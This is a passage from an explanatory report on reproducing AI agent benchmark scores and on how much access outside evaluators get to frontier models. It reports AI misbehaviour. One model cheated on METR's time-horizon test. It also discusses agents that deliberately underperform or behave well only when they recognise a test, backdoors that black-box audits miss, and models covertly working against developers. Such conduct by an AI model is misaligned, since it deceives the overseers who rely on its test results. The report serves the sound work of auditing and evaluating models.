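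The effect of extra time also depended on the size of the model. With more time, the small and medium models finished more often but had lower average scores, while the large model improved on both. A team that repeats a test with a different time limit could therefore find the opposite effect. Asking the agent to check its work had almost no effect, but a tool that scored its current answer against the reference raised scores on every task. To reproduce a test like this, another team would need the model's name, the exact prompt, the list of tools and the time limit.

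### Twelve measures of reliability

A business may want to know more than whether an agent's success rate can be reproduced. Rabanser and colleagues, who proposed the consistency score described earlier, define 12 measures, each scored from 0 to 1, in four groups.

| Group | Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)² over tasks |
| | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average divergence between runs in how often they use each type of action |
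| | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of steps to edit to turn one run's sequence into another's |
| | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average coefficient of variation of cost, time and similar quantities |
| Robustness | Tool faults, changed formats, reworded instructions (three measures) | Accuracy with the change divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
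| | Discrimination | Chance that a success has higher stated confidence than a failure |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (confidence − outcome)² |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of runs that break no rule |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the runs that do |

The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA's research questions and the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench. They ran each task five times under ordinary conditions, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. In further runs, they reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time, or changed the names and formats that the tools used.

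Reliability improved only a little over those two years. Agents chose similar types of action from run to run but in a different order, and all were inconsistent in which tasks they passed. Most handled broken tools and changed formats well, but many did worse when the same request was reworded. Recent models were better at judging their overall chance of success, but on GAIA they were no better at telling their successes from their failures.

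Outcome consistency is probably even lower than the published figures. The researchers estimate a task's pass rate p from K runs, which on average adds 4p(1 − p)/K to the task's consistency score. With five runs, a task that the agent passes half the time gets 0.2 on average, when it should get 0. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that temperature zero may make agents look more reliable than they are in normal use. They used one scaffold per benchmark and had a language model judge the safety measures, so a model's profile could change with a different scaffold or judge.

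### Memory and time limits

Two teams can use the same tasks, scaffold and model and still give the agent different computing resources. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes 2026 runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0 at six resource levels. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. The strictest level stopped any container that exceeded the recommendation even for a moment, while the most generous level had no cap.

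The success rate was 6 points higher with no resource cap than with the strictest one. Up to three times the recommended amount, extra resources mainly prevented crashes. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the success rate hardly changed, because most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6 points, so the agents were solving tasks they could not solve with fewer resources. In one statistics task, some models began by installing a large set of standard software. Under a tight limit, they ran out of memory before writing any code, while a model that wrote the mathematics from scratch could succeed.

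The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both a guaranteed amount and a higher hard limit, and that readers distrust gaps under 3 points unless the set-ups match. Its staff have also noticed, but not measured, changes in scores with the time of day, probably because a busy service answers more slowly and the agent gets less done before its time limit.

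### Does the conclusion survive another scaffold?

Sometimes a result does not hold when the scaffold changes. With the minimal scaffold that Bjarnason and colleagues wrote for their study, the model Devstral-2 beat DeepSWE-preview by 63.5% to 31.4%. With a scaffold called R2E-Gym, Devstral-2 scored 34.9% and DeepSWE-preview 34.4%. DeepSWE-preview had trained with R2E-Gym, which may have helped it there, but most of the change came from Devstral-2 doing far worse. More runs with only one of the scaffolds would have made that comparison more precise, but would not have shown that the gap between the models depended on the scaffold.

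The Princeton team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard had a similar surprise with CORE-Bench. According to its note *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, 36 of the 53 points that Claude Opus 4.5 gained in the re-test described earlier came from switching from the team's standard scaffold to Anthropic's own, Claude Code. The older Opus 4.1 did almost 10 points worse with Claude Code than with the standard scaffold. With the standard scaffold, Opus 4.5 scored 42% and Opus 4.1 scored 51%, but with Claude Code, Opus 4.5 was far ahead. The team suspects that developers now tune models to their own scaffolds, in which case a shared scaffold no longer gives every model an equal chance.

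### What changes over time

| What can drift | What holds it in place | What can still vary |
|---|---|---|
| Software and files in the environment | A pinned container | Memory, processor speed, network |
| Scaffold | Published code, with its version and prompts | Any outside service it calls |
| Live websites | Copies of the sites inside the container | Nothing on the sites, but the copies go out of date |
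| Simulated user | Published instructions and a fixed open-weight model | Its replies from run to run |
| Time limits | A published limit and matching hardware | Response time of a company's model service |
| Model judge | Published marking rules and a fixed model; transcripts for re-marking | Its verdicts on borderline runs |
| Tested model | Control of its weights | Small rounding differences |

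Pinning a container means identifying it by a digest, a code computed from its contents. Many projects instead give a label such as "latest", which the maintainers can later attach to different software. Of the eight papers introducing agent benchmarks that Moghadasi and Ghaderi examined, none gave a digest or reported the cost of running the models. A single person scored the papers, and later work on the same benchmarks may disclose more. A digest doesn't help with anything outside the container. One CORE-Bench task became impossible when its dataset's web address stopped working.

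Released transcripts let other people check the grading, or compare an old judge with a new one on the same runs. They are much less useful for rerunning an agent. An evaluator could feed the recorded tool results to a new run, but only until the agent departs from the transcript. The runs that Bjarnason and colleagues compared typically diverged within the first 1% of the text.

Outsiders can't keep the version of a commercial model fixed themselves. Companies sometimes attach an existing model name to a new version without announcing it, so two tests run a few months apart under the same name may have used different versions. Recording the date of each run lets readers check it against the company's published changes, if there are any. Simulated users and judges that run on commercial models have the same problem. Someone who has the weights can keep the version fixed, but should still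 expect scores to vary. Two of the three models in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues ran on the researchers' own servers, and their scores varied too.

### What a score report needs

Agent tests have no settled reporting standard. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes consistent practices for reproducible AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". The best-practice guide from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover agent tests and refers readers elsewhere for advice on scaffolds, sandboxes and reliability.

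Moghadasi and Ghaderi offer a short file that a harness could write automatically after each run. It identifies the benchmark, the scaffold and the model settings, and records the cost and the reasons for failures. That is a good start, but their template has no place for memory limits or for the result of each task. It also records the prompt only as a hash, a code that lets someone check a copy of the prompt but not recover it. For another team to repeat a test, the report needs at least:

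- the benchmark's version, the exact list of tasks, and the grader's version, including any judge model and its instructions
- the tested model's exact version and settings, and the dates of the runs
- the scaffold's code, full prompt and tools
- the container's digest, the guaranteed and maximum memory and processing power, the time and step limits, and the network access
- the result of every run on every task, and how the harness scored crashes and runs that never finished
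- the tokens, time and money used
- the transcripts, or a way for a checker to see them.

Leaving the task list out of a report can matter even when nobody intends to mislead. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that infrastructure problems led OpenAI to run only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini. If an agent passed 70% of those 477, its score on all 500 could be from 66.8% to 71.4%.

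If a team publishes the result of every run, a second team can calculate how much disagreement to expect. Suppose the first team ran the agent m₁ times on the whole benchmark and the second ran it m₂ times on the same tasks. The difference between their averages has a standard error of σ√(1/m₁ + 1/m₂), where σ is the standard deviation of the benchmark score from run to run. For two single runs with σ = 1.5 points, chance could explain a gap of up to about 4 points. A larger gap is a reason to compare the set-ups line by line, which the second team can do only if the first has published them. Once a company withdraws a model, nobody outside the company can rerun it, and the task results and transcripts are the only evidence left to check.

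## What access do outside evaluators get, and what does it cost?

Companies that keep their models' weights, transcripts and internal tests private also decide how much outsiders can check. In 2026, some of the largest AI developers began letting a few outside evaluators work inside the company, under agreements that limit what the evaluators may see and publish. Two papers from 2024 had already set out the main positions in the debate about how much access an audit needs.

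### The argument that queries are not enough

Casper and colleagues begin by pointing out that a model has far too many possible inputs to test them all. An auditor who can only query the model has to guess which inputs matter, and may miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off. Without further assumptions, an auditor can find failures with a finite number of queries but can't prove that there are none.

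They also argue that an auditor with only black-box access can't study the parts of a system separately. If a filter blocks harmful requests before they reach the model, the auditor sees a refusal and learns nothing about the model itself. The results can also mislead, because a developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain its answers doesn't solve this, since the explanation may not match how it reached them.

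Access to the whole model avoids some of these problems, because an auditor can compute attacks from gradients or use further training to bring out suppressed abilities. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by computing them on open models, then trying them on the closed ones. Internal documents help too, because an auditor who knows what the company has already tested can test something else.

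Casper and colleagues argue that safeguards can make deeper access safe enough, that weak audits do harm by creating false confidence, and that black-box audits would be hard to replace once regulators had adopted them as the norm. They conclude that a high level of scrutiny requires more than black-box access, and that auditors should always state what access they had. They don't claim that access is sufficient, since an auditor with full access can still have bad incentives.

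The first premise is convincing for rare or deliberately hidden failures. It is weaker for an ordinary success rate, which an evaluator can estimate from a random sample of realistic tasks. The benefits of access to a model's internals are also less certain than some of the examples suggest. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who wants to know whether a model flatters users according to their politics. If no classifier could read a user's politics from the model's activations, that would be better evidence that it does not than any set of sample conversations. But an auditor can only show that the classifiers they tried failed, and the readouts that Donnelly and colleagues tested often failed to predict what the model did next.

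### The case for black-box access as the minimum

Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access to the trained model, because it produces evidence about the system that people will actually use. Each further kind of access can expose trade secrets, private data or security weaknesses, and takes up the auditor's limited time.

Cen and Alur accept that queries can't show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, both of which can matter in law. Around 2017, for example, a formula Facebook used to rank posts gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, which unintentionally promoted emotional content. The company didn't detect the problem until 2019. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have led the company to reconsider the formula.

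One way to decide how much more access an auditor needs is to treat the audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor picks a rule, a starting presumption and a tolerated error rate, states assumptions about where the evidence comes from, and works out what evidence would overturn the presumption.

Suppose an agent may pay a forbidden refund in at most 1% of runs, and the auditor runs the refund test 100 times. If the auditor presumes that the agent complies, it takes four forbidden refunds to reject that presumption at the usual 5% level, so an agent that paid three would pass. If the auditor presumes that the agent doesn't comply, even 100 clean runs are too few to reject that presumption, because an agent that pays a forbidden refund in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of producing them (0.99^100). The company would need about 300 clean runs.

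The choice of presumption also affects access. A company gains nothing by giving the auditor more evidence if it is presumed compliant, but has a good reason to open its records if it is presumed noncompliant.

The method also helps identify questions that queries can answer. New York City requires bias audits of hiring software, and its rules concern the rates at which the software selects different groups. Cen and Alur see no clear need for more than black-box access for these audits. But more queries wouldn't help an auditor who suspects that an agent behaves well only when it recognises a test.

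The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both conclude that black-box access is not enough for some purposes, and Cen and Alur cite Casper and colleagues on the value of deeper access in finding out how to fix faults. They differ mainly on the default level of access. Casper and colleagues fear that minimal access will become the norm, and note that Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better checks than direct access to source code. Cen and Alur worry about overly broad access, and think that large-scale audits can't be tailored to each system. Each paper is most persuasive about its own examples, which are hidden failures for Casper and colleagues and selection rates for Cen and Alur.

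### What companies opened in 2026

Agents add a reason for deeper access, because a company may use a new model internally long before releasing it. Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, makes this point in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that tests of the finished model couldn't have caught the July incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. The danger also depends on how well the company monitors its agents, which nobody can measure by querying the model.

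METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, was a pilot study of the risks from agents that AI companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to those models' raw written reasoning. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report.

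When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it had access to the finished model, a "railfree" version (presumably one with fewer safeguards), the raw reasoning, a guide to setting up the scaffold, and updated answers to questions from the pilot. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report. METR had an informal understanding that these staff would check only for confidential information, and it did not change its conclusions at their request. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

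Anthropic went further in October, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get "employee-like access" and publish its own risk assessments. The six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require some redactions.

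The first results came out in November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it.

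For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR read a private version of the report and other internal data, and still partly disagreed with Anthropic. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November, describes agreements with four assessors, each of which gets access to study a particular question. The table combines OpenAI's descriptions, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), with the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

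| Assessor | Question | What OpenAI opens |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would anyone notice? | Released and unreleased models, versions saved during training, training data, test results, monitoring records, some researchers |
| METR | What misbehaviour occurred in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts from training and testing, monitoring records |
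| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | Several models with raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents |
| Goodfire (an interpretability company) | What do the model's internals show about its training? | Model internals |

The assessors can publish, within limits. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although its full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This restriction is serious because outsiders can't test unreleased models themselves.

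OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale criticises the narrow scope, the list of employees pre-approved for interviews, and the lack of access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

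### What the access costs

The risk that companies mention most is the loss of secrets. A competitor could use leaked weights or training methods, and a criminal could run a stolen model without its safeguards. Cen and Alur write that the training procedure is arguably a company's most valuable secret. An auditor who joins a rival could take some of that knowledge along, but Casper and colleagues think employees may be the greater risk, because AI companies regularly recruit researchers from each other.

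The most informative records of an agent are often transcripts of its real work, but these can contain private data. An airline's transcripts, for example, contain its customers' names and travel plans. European privacy law lets regulators handle personal data only where this is necessary and proportionate. A company can remove the names before sharing the transcripts, but this may also remove the evidence that an agent disclosed one customer's booking to another.

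Tests can leak from either the company or the evaluator. If an embedded evaluator publishes a company's internal test questions, they may end up in the training data of future models. An evaluator who runs private tests on the company's computers risks revealing them to the developer, as also happens in black-box tests of a closed model.

Deep access also takes a lot of time. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's assessment at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. That is more than half a year's work for one person, spent on one question at one company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to spend four months at OpenAI. Few organisations could do this for every new model,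 so black-box tests will probably remain the usual way to compare many agents.

Outside evaluators also come to depend on the companies they evaluate. METR took no payment from Anthropic, and Transluce takes none from OpenAI, but both rely on those companies for computing. OpenAI also approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. OpenAI and Transluce plan a deeper assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. An evaluator in that position has some reason to avoid offending the company, even if nobody asks it to soften its findings. Goodfire is less independent still, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks its arrangement looks much like contract work.

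### Technical, physical and legal safeguards

As a technical safeguard, Casper and colleagues propose remote "de facto white-box" access, in which the evaluator's code runs on the company's servers and the evaluator receives only the results. In one version, the evaluator first gets full access to a mock model and mock data. For the refund test, an evaluator could write and debug a probe on the mock model. The company would then run the probe on the real model and return only the scores.

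The company still has to check what the results reveal. Suppose one layer of the model multiplies its input activations h by a table of weights W. An evaluator who could record both h and Wh for enough different inputs could solve for W with ordinary algebra, then repeat this for other layers. But sharing a small subset of the weights would probably do little harm. A rule that only forbids copying weights would therefore allow some leaks and block some harmless requests. Casper and colleagues want a process in which the company can object to a particular request and someone else decides. They describe how to design such remote systems as an open research problem.

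Working on site gives evaluators more flexibility. The company provides a secure room and its own computers, so the model never leaves the building. METR's team at Anthropic and Transluce's team at OpenAI both use their hosts' equipment. Nuclear inspection works similarly, with over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries visiting facilities for the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Legal safeguards include confidentiality agreements, written terms for each audit, and rules against conflicts of interest. Financial auditors have long worked under all three. OpenAI's protocols similarly cover disclosure of conflicts, cooling-off periods and disputes. But US law sets rules for financial auditors' independence, and a public board holds them to common standards, while the AI agreements rest mostly on promises. Anthropic cites its own commitment and a White House accord in which companies pledged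 to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

Most of these safeguards protect the company from the evaluator. The public also needs protection from a company that suppresses bad findings, and the terms on what evaluators can publish matter more for that than the locked room does.

### What a published result should say about access

Some evaluators already disclose a good deal about their access. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) tried to mark every conclusion that drew on non-public evidence, and judged Anthropic's redactions against four criteria. For another review, METR listed the non-public material it had seen, including five redacted passages, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Transluce has promised to report which requests for access OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected Transluce's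 conclusions. It will follow AEF-1, a standard for disclosing the conditions of an evaluation.

A reader of an access-based evaluation needs to know at least the following.

| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The models tested, and their safeguards | A refusal may come from a filter and not from the model |
| Access to transcripts and raw reasoning | Without transcripts, cheating may count as success |
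| Access to activations or further training | Without it, a model that deliberately underperforms is harder to catch |
| Who chose the records and employees that the evaluator saw | The company could leave out unfavourable ones |
| Requests that the company refused | Some questions may have no answer for that reason |
| The company's right to redact or block, and how it used it | A missing criticism means little if the company could remove it |
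| Time spent, payment and other ties | A short or dependent assessment deserves less weight |

The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the second row can matter. METR measured the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. Counting the cheating runs as failures gave about 11 hours, and leaving them out gave 71 hours. Counting them as successes gave over 270 hours, beyond the range the test can measure reliably. An evaluator who saw only passes and fails would have reported the last figure. METR considers none of the three figures robust, but seeing the cheating revealed how uncertain the score was.

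A result of "no problem found" depends on access even more. Let π be the probability, before the audit, that an agent has some hidden fault, and let d be the chance that the audit would detect it. If the audit raises no false alarms, then after a clean result

P(fault) = π(1 − d) / (π(1 − d) + 1 − π).

Suppose that π, the probability of a fault before the audit, is 20%. If the auditor can only send ordinary test questions, and the chance d of detecting the fault is 10%, a clean result lowers the probability of a fault to 18%. If the auditor can also read the transcripts from training and internal use, and this raises d to 90%, a clean result lowers it to 2%. These values of d are invented, and nobody can yet measure d well for real audits. But readers need to know what access the auditor had to guess which case is closer to the real audit.
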